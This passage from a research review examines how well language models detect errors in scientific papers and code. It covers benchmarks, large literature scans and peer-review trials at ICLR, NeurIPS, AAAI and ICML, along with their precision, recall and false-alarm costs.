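o3's estimated precision here is almost five times its 6.1% on SPOT. The papers and the prompts differ, but much of the gap probably comes from giving credit for true reports outside the key. The higher figure depends on the judges, though, and they disagreed a lot. Gemini alone would have approved 55% of o3's reports, and o3 alone 37%. Gemini was also the more generous judge of hits. When a model reported a missing factor in an unnumbered equation and the authors had withdrawn the paper over equation 13, Gemini called it "extremely likely" that the two were the same. No human expert checked the judges' decisions.

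### When a paper and its code disagree

*SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) tested whether models given both a paper's manuscript and its code detect when the code implements a different method from the one described.

In one case, the paper describes a network layer that multiplies its input f by a learned quantity σ and adds another, μ, so that the output is σf + μ. But the code first passes σ and μ through a sigmoid, a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The coded layer can therefore never amplify its input or subtract from it, although the paper's formula allows both. Anyone who replicated the method from the paper alone would build a different network.

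Baumgärtner and Gurevych searched for discrepancies between papers and their code in 10,636 public problem reports from 1,890 GitHub repositories and in 171 papers reporting attempts to reproduce earlier work. Models picked out possible discrepancies, and people discarded those that did not qualify. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then checked the rest against the paper and the code, and people settled the cases where the two models disagreed. This produced 92 real discrepancies, 42 from GitHub and 50 from the reproduction papers. GPT-5 created another 543 by altering the code of other projects, including some in physics, biology and engineering.

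SciCoQA doesn't count ordinary bugs as discrepancies, or settings that a user can change to match the paper. So it doesn't test whether a model can find a bug that produces wrong numbers.

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini did best of the 22 models, each finding 46.7% of the real discrepancies between papers and their code. GPT-5 found 70.0% of the artificial discrepancies, but it had written them itself. Models did worst when a paper left out an important step that was in the code. Code contains many details that a paper doesn't need to mention, so the model has to judge which omissions matter. Models also scored lower on longer papers and larger codebases.

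Unlike Son and colleagues, Baumgärtner and Gurevych checked a large sample of the reports that matched nothing in their key. They went through 224 of them, from 20 papers in fields they knew well. They judged 94% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's to be correct, 86% of GPT-5's, and 67% of those from GPT-OSS 20B, a small model with openly available weights. Under SPOT's rule, every one of these would have been a false alarm. They then added the confirmed discrepancies to the key, apart from minor ones, and scored the models again:

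| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 41% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 70% | 56% |

The high precision is partly due to the base rate, since the new key has 129 discrepancies for 20 papers, more than six per paper. The task may also be easier, because the model can compare two texts directly instead of judging whether an unfamiliar argument holds.

Baumgärtner and Gurevych worry more about missed discrepancies between a paper and its code than about false alarms, because a person can filter out a false alarm, but a report that misses a discrepancy gives false assurance. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) cites SciCoQA as showing that automated checks of this kind are feasible. The results support that claim for a tool that suggests places to look, but not for one that certifies that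 the code matches the paper, because even the best models miss about half of the discrepancies.

### Whether models remember the retraction

A model might find a known error because the retraction notice was in its training data. Zhang and Abernethy, who tested models on papers from 2007 to 2024, consider this unlikely because models rarely memorise individual documents. They also turned off web search so that the models could not look up the withdrawal comments.

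*Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) offers some support for their view. Thelwall gave three open-weight models without internet access the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles and asked whether each had been retracted. The models identified only 12 to 18% as retracted, and their explanations were often wrong. They should have memorised even less about an obscure preprint that its author quietly withdrew. However, larger models may have memorised more, and training on discussions of a paper could help a model even if it can't identify the paper as retracted.

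Models may also have relied on memory in SciCoQA. Most did worst on papers from 2025, which were largely missing from their training data. When Baumgärtner and Gurevych removed the paper and left only the code, the leading models kept about half of their recall on the real cases. Some of that recall comes from descriptions of the method in the code repository, but some may come from memory.

The risk also grows as a benchmark ages. SPOT's papers were new to most of the models that Son and colleagues tested, but Baumgärtner and Gurevych give January 2025 as the end of the Gemini family's training data, after most of those papers had appeared. PAT's synthesis agent can also search the web, and Jayaram and colleagues do not mention blocking pages that show why a paper was withdrawn. The counterexample for the Banach space paper, however, suggests that PAT did real mathematical work in at least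 that case.

### How withdrawn papers differ from ordinary ones

These collections include an error only if somebody noticed it, the author admitted it, and the record describes it clearly. Zhang and Abernethy's screening removed four-fifths of the papers with a critical error, mostly because the comment describing the error was too vague. The remaining errors may be easier to find than those nobody has noticed in the literature. They also come from a narrow range of fields. About 80% of the papers in Zhang and Abernethy's test are in mathematics and physics, so the test provides little evidence about medicine or psychology.

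Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Beyond Imitation* that SPOT and the withdrawn-paper test both prompt models specifically to find errors, so they don't show what a system would notice while writing a general review. Alharbi's results with planted errors suggest that the difference between the two tasks could be large.

The most serious limitation is that SPOT and the withdrawn-paper test contain only papers with a known error, so they can't measure how often a model objects to a sound paper. Thelwall's results show how misleading this could be. He asked the same three models whether ordinary published articles contained "clear errors" in their methods and told them to leave out anything they were unsure about. Gemma 3 reported clear errors in at least 97% of the articles in each of eight journals, and GPT-OSS 120B did so in 58 to 95%, depending on the journal. Thelwall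 looked at some of the claims for 30 articles. Two seemed plausible but were too complex for him to be sure about. The others were wrong or concerned trivial slips, such as a missing decimal point.

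## Searches of the published literature for unknown errors

Researchers can also run a checker over papers that nobody has complained about, then ask experts to judge a sample of its reports. If the sample is random, the share that the experts confirm estimates the checker's precision. Multiplying that share by the total number of reports estimates how many real errors the checker found. This method doesn't measure recall, because the experts never see the errors that the checker missed. To measure recall, researchers still have to plant errors.

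A team at Columbia University's School of Nursing used this design to look for references to works that don't exist. According to Columbia Nursing's *Fake references are not only a medical problem* (2026), the team's software checked 21.6 million references in 500,000 science, engineering and computing papers. It classified 1,135 as fabricated because it could not find the cited titles in online databases. Two independent experts reviewed a random sample of 400 and confirmed that 85.8% were fabricated. If the rest resemble the sample, about 970 of the 1,135 are fabricated and about 160 are false alarms.

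Fabricated references are so rare that a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 would have hidden them among more than 20,000 false reports. The software avoided this because it checked a narrow question with a definite answer. It is much harder to determine whether a proof fails or a dose is wrong, and this requires someone who knows the subject.

### A safety limit wrong by a factor of ten

In late 2024, news media around the world warned that black plastic cooking utensils contained worrying levels of flame retardants linked to cancer. The warning came from a paper that compared people's exposure to one of these chemicals with a safe limit. An arithmetic mistake made the limit in the paper ten times too low, so an exposure that seemed to reach the limit was only about a tenth of the correct limit.

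Researchers soon showed that a language model could have spotted the mistake in seconds, according to a *Nature* article excerpted in *AI tools are spotting errors in research papers* (Nexus of Ethics, Psychology, Morality, Philosophy and Health Care, 2025). They already knew about the mistake, so this didn't show how often the model would raise false alarms.

Readers found this mistake quickly, probably because so many people had heard about the utensils. Other mistakes can go unnoticed for decades. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* describes how Sebastian Pios, a chemist at Zhejiang Lab in Hangzhou, used an AI model to predict boiling points and noticed that its predictions kept differing from the values in a widely used reference database. He assumed the model was wrong until he checked the original papers and found that the errors were in the database.

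### The Black Spatula Project and YesNoError

The utensil story led to two attempts to search the literature on a large scale. Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur, started the Black Spatula Project, an open-source effort with about eight active developers and hundreds of volunteer advisers. By early 2025 it had analysed around 500 papers. Matt Schlicht, an AI entrepreneur, founded YesNoError, which used its own cryptocurrency to pay for the work. He claimed it had analysed more than 37,000 papers in two months.

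Both systems extracted the text, tables and images from a paper, then prompted a reasoning model with a description of the material and the kinds of error to look for. The model might read the paper several times, either to look for a different kind of error each time or to cross-check its results. This cost between 15 cents and a few dollars per paper, according to Elizabeth Gibney's *Nature* article, quoted by the blogger lennxa in *AI Checks Papers for Errors*. YesNoError ran several agents in parallel, each trained on synthetic data to find a specific type of error, and a model combined their reports.

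heise online's *No more calculation errors?* gives the Black Spatula Project's rate of false alarms as about 10%. If this means that 10% of its reports were wrong, the tool was very precise. If it means that the tool raised a false alarm on 10% of sound papers, most of its reports could still be wrong, because sound papers outnumber seriously flawed ones. YesNoError posted its reports on a public website, and people had yet to verify many of them.

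Newman told *Nature* that the biggest bottleneck was finding experts to confirm the reports. As a rough illustration, if YesNoError had reported a flaw in one of every five papers, and a specialist had needed an hour to settle each report, two months of scanning would have created 7,400 hours of work. That is about four years of full-time work for one person, and it would require specialists from many different fields.

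The Black Spatula Project asked volunteers to add their names and fields to a list. YesNoError planned to reward reviewers with cryptocurrency through ResearchHub, which already paid researchers this way. Payment could attract more reviewers but may also encourage them to hurry. CoinDesk notes that users could request priority reviews of particular papers, which would help a worried author but also anyone who wanted to attack a rival.

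Neither project seems to have solved this problem. FQxI's *The AI Paper Proofers* reports that the Black Spatula Project quickly became far more complicated than Newman had imagined. In May 2026, the project's website still suggested that volunteers try o1 and Claude 3.5, models from 2024, so the project had probably lost momentum. CoinMarketCap's *Latest yesnoerror (YNE) News Update* (2025), an automated summary that deserves little trust, reports that YesNoError began public testing in August 2025 and was checking more than 500 papers a day. Its token was still listed for trading in June 2026. These facts don't show how often YesNoError's reports were right.

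### Mistakes in machine-learning papers

Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, checked fewer papers but had people verify some of the reported mistakes. They counted only objective mistakes, those with a clear right or wrong answer, such as an incorrect formula, a miscalculation, or a number in the text that contradicts a table. They told the models not to comment on novelty, writing quality or the choice of experiments.

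Their checker used GPT-5 twice, first to look for mistakes and then to examine each reported mistake and discard those it judged to be false alarms. The second run also marked mistakes as potentially substantive if they could change some of the results, alter how a reader interprets them, or confuse a typical reader in a way that isn't obvious. The process cost less than $0.50 per paper.

Bianchi and colleagues ran the checker on 2,500 randomly chosen papers from ICLR, NeurIPS and TMLR:

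| Venue | Reported mistakes per paper, earliest period | Reported mistakes per paper, 2025 | Papers with a potentially substantive mistake, all years |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 3.8 (2021) | 5.9 | 30.8% |
| ICLR | 4.1 (2018) | 5.2 | 23.8% |
| TMLR | 5.0 (2022–23) | 5.5 | 36.0% |

The checker reported at least one mistake in 99.2% of the papers, and 54% of the reported mistakes were in mathematics. Many were trivial. For example, one paper gave the number of optimisation steps as 500 in the text and 1,000 in a table. But in another paper, a single invalid step undermined three of the four main theoretical results.

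The checker also objected to a proof in a 2021 ICLR paper about neural networks that process graphs, which are sets of points joined by links. The theorem implied that, under certain conditions, such a network never gives two different graphs the same output. A human reviewer confirmed that it was false with a small counterexample:

- Each of two graphs has two unconnected points. The points carry the numbers 0 and 2 in one graph, and 1 and 3 in the other.
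- The network has one layer, which turns 0 into 1, 1 into 0, 2 into 3, and 3 into 2. The theorem's conditions allow this.
- The output depends on all the numbers from before and after the layer, without regard to their order. The first graph gives 0, 2, 1, 3 and the second gives 1, 3, 0, 2.

Both graphs produce the same four numbers, so the network cannot tell them apart.

To estimate precision, Bianchi and colleagues examined all 316 reports on 60 papers and confirmed 263 of them, or 83.2%. However, they were judging their own tool. They drew the 60 papers only from those with at least one potentially substantive mistake, which excludes most of the papers in the study, so precision on the rest could be higher or lower.

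The human reviewers and the checker disagreed about how serious some mistakes were. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, the human reviewers called 86 substantive and the checker called 76 substantive, but only 62 were called substantive by both. The human reviewers also disagreed among themselves, so Bianchi and colleagues advise caution about the exact number of substantive mistakes.

They estimated recall by planting errors in five of their own papers. They made three altered copies of each paper, with six errors per copy, and ran the checker on every copy three times. On average, it found 60% of the 90 errors. It found mathematical errors most often (67%) and incorrect cross-references least often (54%).

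The checker reported 4.66 mistakes per paper. If 83.2% of these were real and the checker found 60% of all mistakes, a rough estimate of the true average is 4.66 × 0.832 / 0.6, or about 6.5 per paper. This supports Bianchi and colleagues' view that their counts may be too low, provided that real mistakes are about as hard to find as the ones they planted.

### Whether longer papers explain the rise

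Longer files probably explain part of NeurIPS's 55% rise over four years. The conference did not require authors to put appendices in the main PDF until 2024–2025, so the checker may have had less text to search in earlier papers. ICLR has generally asked for appendices in the same file, and its count rose by 27% over seven years.

Bianchi and colleagues therefore repeated the NeurIPS analysis on only the first ten pages of each paper, the maximum length of the main text. The number of reported mistakes and the share of papers with a potentially substantive mistake still rose, so the extra appendices can't fully explain the increase.

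However, ten pages may now contain more equations and tables than before. The same error rate per equation would then produce more errors per page. Counting errors per equation or per table would show whether papers have become less accurate or just denser.

More false alarms could also have contributed. The PDF-to-text software once dropped a square root, so the checker flagged a correct formula. The checker also misread the indentation in an algorithm and flagged a correctly defined symbol because other papers use that letter for something else. Denser papers create more opportunities for such mistakes. The 83.2% is an average over the whole sample, so it can't show whether precision changed from year to year.

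### Counterexamples to theorems on arXiv

Theorems are a good target for a search because a single counterexample can refute one. Tim Gehrunger, a postdoctoral researcher at ETH Zurich, and four colleagues used this in a study for MathArena, which evaluates language models on mathematics. As he explains in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), they asked GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, to extract the main theorems from papers on arXiv and search for explicit counterexamples. They divided the results into four grades:

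| Result | January 2025 to July 2026 (656 papers) | August and September 2026 (137 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample found | 35.67% | 60.58% |
| Edge: the intended meaning is clear, but the literal statement has a gap | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor: an error with a simple repair | 30.49% | 16.06% |
| Major: a central claim needs reworking | 5.95% | 1.46% |

The rate of major errors fell from 5.95% to 1.46%, but the recent figure represents only two of 137 papers. If the true rate had stayed at 5.95%, a sample of that size would contain two or fewer papers with major errors about 1% of the time. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, although the 95% confidence interval for the recent rate runs from about 0.2% to 5.2%. The share of papers with any kind of counterexample, major or not, fell from 64% to 39%, which is firmer evidence of a change.

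Gehrunger writes that each counterexample was "verified and classified by severity" but doesn't say whether people or software did so. This matters less than it would for a vague criticism, because counterexamples are quick to check. Someone still has to judge whether the author obviously meant to exclude the case, which would make the counterexample an edge case rather than an error.

He suspects that some authors already check their drafts with AI and correct what it finds. Colleagues have told him they do, and more than a quarter of arXiv papers from those two months acknowledged using AI. He also mentions that AI may now write some of the arguments, and that errors in them may be harder for a model to detect.

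Even if authors' own checks explain the fall, the papers may have improved less than it suggests. Authors who screen their drafts with a model remove the errors that models can detect, so a later search with a similar model will find few errors, even if the ones that models miss are as common as before. To learn how many remain, someone would have to check the recent papers another way, such as by having specialists read a random sample.

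Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, describes a much smaller search, in which he used AI to check a few dozen published papers in areas he knows. The AI reported mistakes in five, all of which he confirmed himself. One was his own 2023 paper, in which ChatGPT 5.6 Sol found a flaw in the proof of a theorem, though its assessment was that the theorem still held. His co-author had noticed the same flaw a few months earlier.

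Some of the other reports were counterexamples to published theorems. Castillo-Ramirez could check a counterexample far faster than he could check every proof in a paper. He doesn't know how many mistakes the AI missed.

### What makes a checker usable

Thelwall's study shows that such a search can be unreliable. Besides Gemma 3 and GPT-OSS 120B, he tested DeepSeek R1 70B, which reported "clear errors" in 58 to 86% of the articles it gave a clear answer on, depending on the journal. The results depended more on the model than on the journal. For the journal *Humanities*, Gemma reported clear errors in 97% of the articles, while the other two models did so in 58%. The articles were the same, so much of the difference came from the models' tendency to answer yes.

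If 6% of papers have a serious error and Gemma flags all of them but also 97% of the sound ones, a flagged paper has a 6.2% chance of containing a serious error, barely higher than the 6% chance for any paper.

A checker that flags nearly every paper can still be useful. GPT-5 reported mistakes in 99.2% of the papers in *To Err Is Human*, a higher share than some of Thelwall's models. But people confirmed five-sixths of the reports they examined, while most of the claims that Thelwall checked were wrong or trivial. To evaluate a checker that reports several mistakes per paper, an expert has to judge whether each report is right and how serious the mistake is, instead of counting the flagged papers.

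The questions also differed. Thelwall asked whether an article had clear errors in "the design or application of its research methods". Almost any study could have had a larger sample or a better control group, and a model can easily present such a limitation as an error. Bianchi and colleagues excluded complaints about experimental design. Gehrunger's team asked for a counterexample, and a model that finds none has nothing to report, as happened with GPT-6.1 Sol for more than a third of the older papers.

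Thelwall's models were also weaker, but a strong model is not enough to make the results reliable. In November 2026, Casey Handmer announced that he had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers using Claude Opus 5.5, the model that found 96% of the planted errors in the 2008 medical manuscripts. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026), by a computer scientist who works with astronomers, says that many of the 872 were the AI's own errors.

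In the announcement, Handmer mentioned an audit of 50,000 papers, but most were only screened superficially for problems such as plagiarism, retractions and chatbot-written text, and this screening found very little. A closer look at 659 papers, including the 200 most cited, produced the 872 alleged major errors, or about 1.3 per paper.

Durrett's colleague Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist at the University of Virginia, checked a few of the claims about papers he knew. The first on the list concerned simulations of how heavy elements build up in galaxies. Claude objected that the simulations matched observations only because the paper mixed different methods of calibrating the measurements. Torrey thought the paper's claim of a match was perhaps generous but had evidence behind it, and he did not consider it an error. He also thought Claude's correction relied too much on one calibration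 that astronomers generally avoid using alone.

Torrey co-authored one of the studies that criticise the paper's claim, so he was not simply defending the paper. But he chose papers he already knew and looked at only a few. His analysis shows that the list contains false alarms, but not what share of the 872 are false. Astrophysicists would have to judge a random sample to estimate that share.

### Harm to authors from false alarms

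Handmer's list names the papers, so each false alarm is a public accusation against their authors. Most readers can't judge whether a complaint about calibration is sound, and an author may have to spend hours answering an objection that cost a few cents to produce. Academica's *How AI tools are being used to identify errors in research papers* notes that researchers also worried about false positives and damage to reputations from the Black Spatula Project and YesNoError.

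Even a fairly precise checker would produce many false reports. The checker in *To Err Is Human* produced about 11,650 reports on 2,500 papers. If 83.2% of them were correct, publishing the full list would expose authors to almost 2,000 false accusations. Correct reports can also do harm, because the list could include a missing minus sign alongside a refuted theorem. When nearly every paper has a reported mistake, anyone who dislikes a paper's conclusion can cite a mistake to discredit it.

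The Black Spatula Project tried to avoid this by contacting authors privately. An author can then answer a false alarm before anyone else sees it, and is often the person best able to settle the question. But an author can also ignore a correct report, and readers will go on relying on the paper. YesNoError's public lists would have warned those readers, though many of the warnings were unverified. Bianchi and colleagues recommend treating a report as only a possible mistake until a person has verified it.

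Both projects also wanted authors to use their tools before submitting a paper. Gehrunger gives mathematicians the same advice, and suggests that they check their older papers too. This makes false alarms much less costly, because they stay private and the author already knows the argument. It also eases the shortage of experts, since every author brings one. A checker can even help with the repair. For 240 confirmed mistakes, GPT-5 suggested 207 corrections, of which people judged 157 adequate. That is about 65% of the mistakes. (The 75.8% in the paper's abstract leaves out the mistakes for which GPT-5 offered no correction.)

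An author who checks a paper alone can still dismiss a correct objection out of overconfidence or because a deadline is close. Castillo-Ramirez therefore proposes that journals offer an AI check at submission and ask referees to examine any concrete objections. This would make real errors harder to ignore, but referees would have to deal with some of the false alarms.

He notes that journals rarely publish corrections to papers already in print and that experts often know about mistakes nobody has written down. He proposes a public record of reported mistakes that shows whether anyone has confirmed or fixed them. Readers could then tell an untested allegation from an established error, but an unconfirmed report might still damage an author's reputation. Keeping reports private until someone confirms them would be safer, but this again requires experts with time to spare. Even then, journals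 may be slow to act. At the time of Columbia's audit, only two of the 619 papers with apparently fabricated references had been retracted.

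## Trials at machine-learning conferences

Since 2024, machine-learning conferences have tested language models on live submissions to learn what happens in practice. A checker that finds real errors in published papers may still do little for peer review, because reviewers with a deadline can ignore it, trust it too much, or use it without telling anyone. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS each designed a trial with random assignment, which separates the effect of the AI from differences between people who choose to use it and people who don't. AAAI and several others gave the AI to everyone eligible and asked people what they thought.

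### Feedback on reviews at ICLR 2025

In the ICLR 2025 trial, an AI system gave reviewers feedback on their reviews. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, the Review Feedback Agent, which read each review together with the paper and sent the reviewer suggestions. It looked for vague criticisms, which it asked the reviewer to make specific; questions that the paper already answered; and unprofessional remarks. Thakkar and colleagues designed it to improve the points a reviewer had already made, without adding new ones.

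The agent consisted of five calls to Claude Sonnet 3.5. Two calls drafted suggestions independently, a third merged them, a fourth removed inaccurate or petty ones, and a fifth put the rest into a standard format. Four automated reliability tests then checked that the feedback was constructive, was addressed to the reviewer, did not just repeat the review, and was correctly formatted. If the feedback failed, the agent started again, and after a second failure it sent nothing. The process took about a minute and cost about 50 cents per review.

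In one case, a reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The agent pointed out that a table in the paper gave results for Llama 2, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3. Such corrections were rare because the agent had to be certain of the misunderstanding and quote the passage that proved it. In most of its suggestions, the agent asked reviewers to be more specific.

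Thakkar and colleagues randomly divided the papers into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews would get feedback. This selected 22,467 of the 44,831 reviews for feedback. The agent sent feedback on 18,946 of them, found nothing to improve in 2,692, and failed its own tests on 829. Only the reviewer and the programme chairs could see the feedback, and the reviewer could ignore it.

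Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. This comparison is slightly unfair because it excludes reviews that the agent already considered good from the feedback group but not from the control group. If every selected review is counted, at least 22.4% of the feedback group revised, which is 13 percentage points more than in the control group.

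Reviewers adopted an estimated 12,222 suggestions, about 18% of those they received. Claude made this estimate by comparing the reviews before and after the suggestions. Some of the changes were small. One reviewer had complained that a paper tested its method on only one kind of visual task, and the agent offered two sample questions about other tasks. The reviewer added both to the review word for word.

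The effects on the whole group were modest:

| Outcome | Control group | Feedback group |
|---|---|---|
| Words added to the review after submission | 7 | 21 |
| Words in the authors' reply | 807 | 855 |
| Words in the reviewer's response to that reply | 110 | 116 |
| Papers accepted | 30.8% | 32.3% |

Reviewers who revised after getting feedback added 80 words on average, but they had chosen to do so, and reviewers who submitted early were more likely to revise. The 14-word difference in the table is the effect of being randomly assigned to get feedback. The authors' longer replies may mean that they had clearer criticisms to answer, or just more text.

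The difference in acceptance was not statistically significant. With groups of this size, its margin of error is about 1.8 percentage points, so the trial can't rule out a small increase. Even if the acceptance rate didn't change, better reviews could help area chairs choose better papers.

Two AI researchers compared 100 reviews before and after revision, without knowing which version was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. However, Thakkar and colleagues chose only reviews whose reviewers had received three or four suggestions and adopted more than 60% of them. The result shows that a review usually reads better when the reviewer accepts most of the advice, which few did. In their summary for the conference, *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, Zou and Thakkar write that the feedback improved quality "in 89% of the cases" but don't mention how the reviews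 were chosen.

For *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) surveyed and interviewed reviewers who had received the feedback. The reviewers considered it relevant but doubted that it had much substance. They welcomed help with clarity but resisted suggestions that challenged their authority to judge the paper.

One participant shared a feedback email that helps explain this. The reviewer had objected that the authors tested their method mainly on one unpopular family of models, and had suggested a more popular one. The agent called the suggestion helpful and proposed asking the authors why they chose theirs. It did not say whether the objection was fair.

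### Why longer reviews look better

The main objection to the ICLR result is that people tend to rate longer reviews more highly, even when the extra text is worthless. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues demonstrated this at NeurIPS 2022 in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*. They padded ten reviews from 200–300 words to 600–850 by repeating the reviewing instructions and copying in the paper's abstract, then randomly assigned 458 reviewers to rate either a short review or a padded one.

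Raters gave the padded reviews an average score of 4.29 out of seven and the originals 3.73. They also gave the padded reviews higher marks for understanding the paper, covering it fully, supporting their claims and being constructive. Goldberg and colleagues warn that this bias could make language models seem more effective in peer review than they are.

Length bias probably doesn't account for all of the 89% preference at ICLR. The reviewers who revised added 80 words on average, while Goldberg and colleagues added at least 300. A rater who sees both versions of a review can also tell whether the added text is informative. The two raters may well have been right that the revised reviews were clearer.

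But a clearer review does not necessarily catch more errors. If a reviewer has overlooked a broken proof, the Review Feedback Agent will help clarify the reviewer's other criticisms but will not address the proof. Overlooked errors may be common. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* cites an experiment at an earlier machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had inserted.

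### A model for reviewers to question at NeurIPS 2026

An experiment at NeurIPS 2026 gives the model a chance to affect what reviewers find. NeurIPS built a language model into the website where reviewers do their work, so that they can ask it about the paper. For each paper, the experiment randomly assigns a participating reviewer to one of three conditions:

1. The reviewer works without the model.
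2. The reviewer can use the model freely, with minimal guidance.
3. The reviewer can use the model with more structured guidance.

Area chairs assess the reviews without knowing whether the reviewer had the model's help. The website records every exchange with the model, so researchers can see whether a reviewer asked it to check a proof or only to tidy a paragraph. The assignment changes from paper to paper, so the same person can review one paper with help and another without it. This removes much of the noise from comparing careful reviewers with careless ones.

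Blinding prevents area chairs from favouring or punishing a review because they know AI was involved, but they can still see its length, so it doesn't prevent length bias. The experiment includes only reviewers who agreed to take part and papers whose authors agreed, so the results may not apply to people who dislike AI reviewing. A reviewer in the first condition could also use a chatbot in another window, which would shrink the measured effect.

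### One AI review for every paper at AAAI-26

AAAI went further and published the AI's own reviews. All 22,977 papers that entered full review for its 2026 conference received one clearly labelled AI review and at least two human ones (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*). The AI gave no score or recommendation and didn't replace any reviewer. The senior committee members who decided which papers should advance could read its review, and authors could reply to it.

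The system first converted each PDF into text and gave the model both versions. It then examined the paper in five stages:

1. *Story:* how the paper defines and motivates its problem.
2. *Presentation:* whether the paper is clear.
3. *Evaluations:* whether the experiments are sufficient. The model could run Python code.
4. *Correctness:* whether the mathematics and algorithms are right. The model could again run code.
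5. *Significance:* how the work relates to earlier research. The model could search the web.

Each stage had access to the results of the earlier ones. The model combined the findings into a review, checked its draft for unsupported claims and inconsistencies with the paper, and revised it. Another automated check looked for problems such as text that revealed the authors' identities, and people inspected what it flagged. The batch took less than a day and cost less than $1 per paper. OpenAI donated the computing credits.

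Biswas and colleagues then surveyed authors and committee members. Respondents rated individual reviews, human or AI, by saying how strongly they agreed with a series of statements, on a scale from −2 to 2. The AI reviews did better on six of nine criteria and worse on three:

| Criterion | Difference between average ratings |
|---|---|
| Identifies technical errors | AI better by 0.67 |
| Raises points the respondent had not considered | AI better by 0.61 |
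| Suggests improvements to the presentation | AI better by 0.54 |
| Suggests improvements to the research design | AI better by 0.49 |
| Is thorough | AI better by 0.48 |
| Overemphasises minor issues | AI worse by 0.38 |
| Contains technical errors | AI worse by 0.22 |
| Makes wrong or unhelpful suggestions | AI worse by 0.11 |

(The table leaves out the sixth criterion on which the AI did better, where its lead was smaller.)

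Respondents thought the AI caught more errors than human reviewers did but also made more of its own. In written comments, they praised it for turning criticisms into concrete revisions, for its thoroughness, and for catching technical mistakes that human reviewers had missed. They complained most often that it was poor at judging a paper's novelty and importance. They also complained that it criticized minor points, wrote too much, misread parts of papers, and lacked a feel for the field.

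Overall, 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI had raised concerns that a human would have had difficulty catching, but 49.4% agreed that it had missed points that a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their view of the paper. Among authors, 34.4% agreed that the AI had raised important points that the human reviewers had left out, and 37.6% disagreed.

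These figures come from 5,834 responses, 2,009 about AI reviews and 3,825 about human ones. Authors contributed 575 of the responses about AI reviews, roughly one for every 40 papers. The large number of responses makes the averages precise, but the respondents may not be typical. People who were impressed or annoyed by the AI may have been more likely to answer, and nobody knows which group was larger.

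The comparison also favours the AI because authors tend to give lower ratings to reviews that recommend rejection. Goldberg and colleagues found that authors gave an average of 4.65 out of seven to reviews that recommended accepting their paper and 3.24 to those that recommended rejecting it. The bias was still significant among reviews that other people had rated about equally. At AAAI, only the human reviewers gave scores, so authors angry about a low score could blame only them. Authors whose papers were rejected in the first phase received the survey with the decision. This bias may be why authors preferred the AI by a larger margin than committee members did.

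Resentment can't explain the whole preference, because authors whose papers were accepted also rated the AI reviews as more thorough. Length may also have contributed to the preference, since respondents found the AI reviews too long. The survey measured whether people believed the AI had identified technical errors, and someone would have to check the alleged errors to confirm that it had.

### Inserted weaknesses in AAAI papers

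Biswas and colleagues tested the system more directly with a benchmark called SPECS. They had a language model insert one weakness at a time into the source files of papers accepted by the previous year's conference. Unlike FLAWS, SPECS also covers weaknesses in areas such as presentation and has the system write an ordinary review. A model then judged whether the review explicitly identified the inserted weakness.

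The table compares a review from a single prompt, the output of the stage designed for that type of weakness, and the final review:

| Type of weakness | Number | Single prompt | Specialised stage | Final review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 153 | 35% | 67% | 67% |
| Presentation | 173 | 42% | 52% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 159 | 52% | 67% | 75% |
| Correctness | 144 | 61% | 69% | 76% |
| Significance | 154 | 26% | 53% | 45% |
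| All | 783 | 43% | 61% | 64% |

The full system found about 50% more weaknesses than a single prompt. It also used the model many more times per paper, so, as with Google's PAT, some of the gain may come from the extra computation rather than the division into stages.

For significance, the final review was worse than the specialised stage. The model had found some weaknesses but left them out when it combined its findings. Shortening a list of criticisms to make it easier to read can remove correct ones along with false ones.

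SPECS measures recall, so it doesn't show how many of the other criticisms in a review were wrong. The only evidence of this is the survey, whose respondents thought the AI made more mistakes than people did. The committee that the pilot was meant to help also had to check the AI reviews.

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* reports a survey at ICML 2026 in which just over half of respondents favoured some use of labelled AI reviews. Of all respondents, 22.2% wanted one for every submission and 31.7% wanted one only for authors who ask. Another 29.9% opposed AI reviews altogether, and the rest were unsure.

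### Advice to authors before they submit

STOC and ICML gave AI feedback only to authors, not to reviewers. In November 2025, STOC let authors run their drafts through the Paper Assistant Tool (PAT). In *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists*, Cohen-Addad and Woodruff (2025) report that authors opted in for more than 80% of the papers submitted by the time the experiment ended. ICML made the same offer in January 2026, and PAT commented on about 4,500 papers, taking around half an hour for each.

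Both conferences surveyed the authors afterwards. Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, in *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*, received 869 responses:

- 92.1% of respondents would use PAT again.
- 73.3% found its feedback very or mostly helpful, and 1.6% found it of no use.
- 35.4% of those with theoretical results said that it identified significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix.
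- 31% of those with experimental results said that it led them to run new experiments.

At STOC, 11.6% of 124 respondents reported significant theoretical gaps. In their later paper on PAT, Jayaram and colleagues suggest that the ICML figure was higher because ICML is not a theory conference and its authors may write less rigorous proofs. The team had also changed the tool between the two conferences, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

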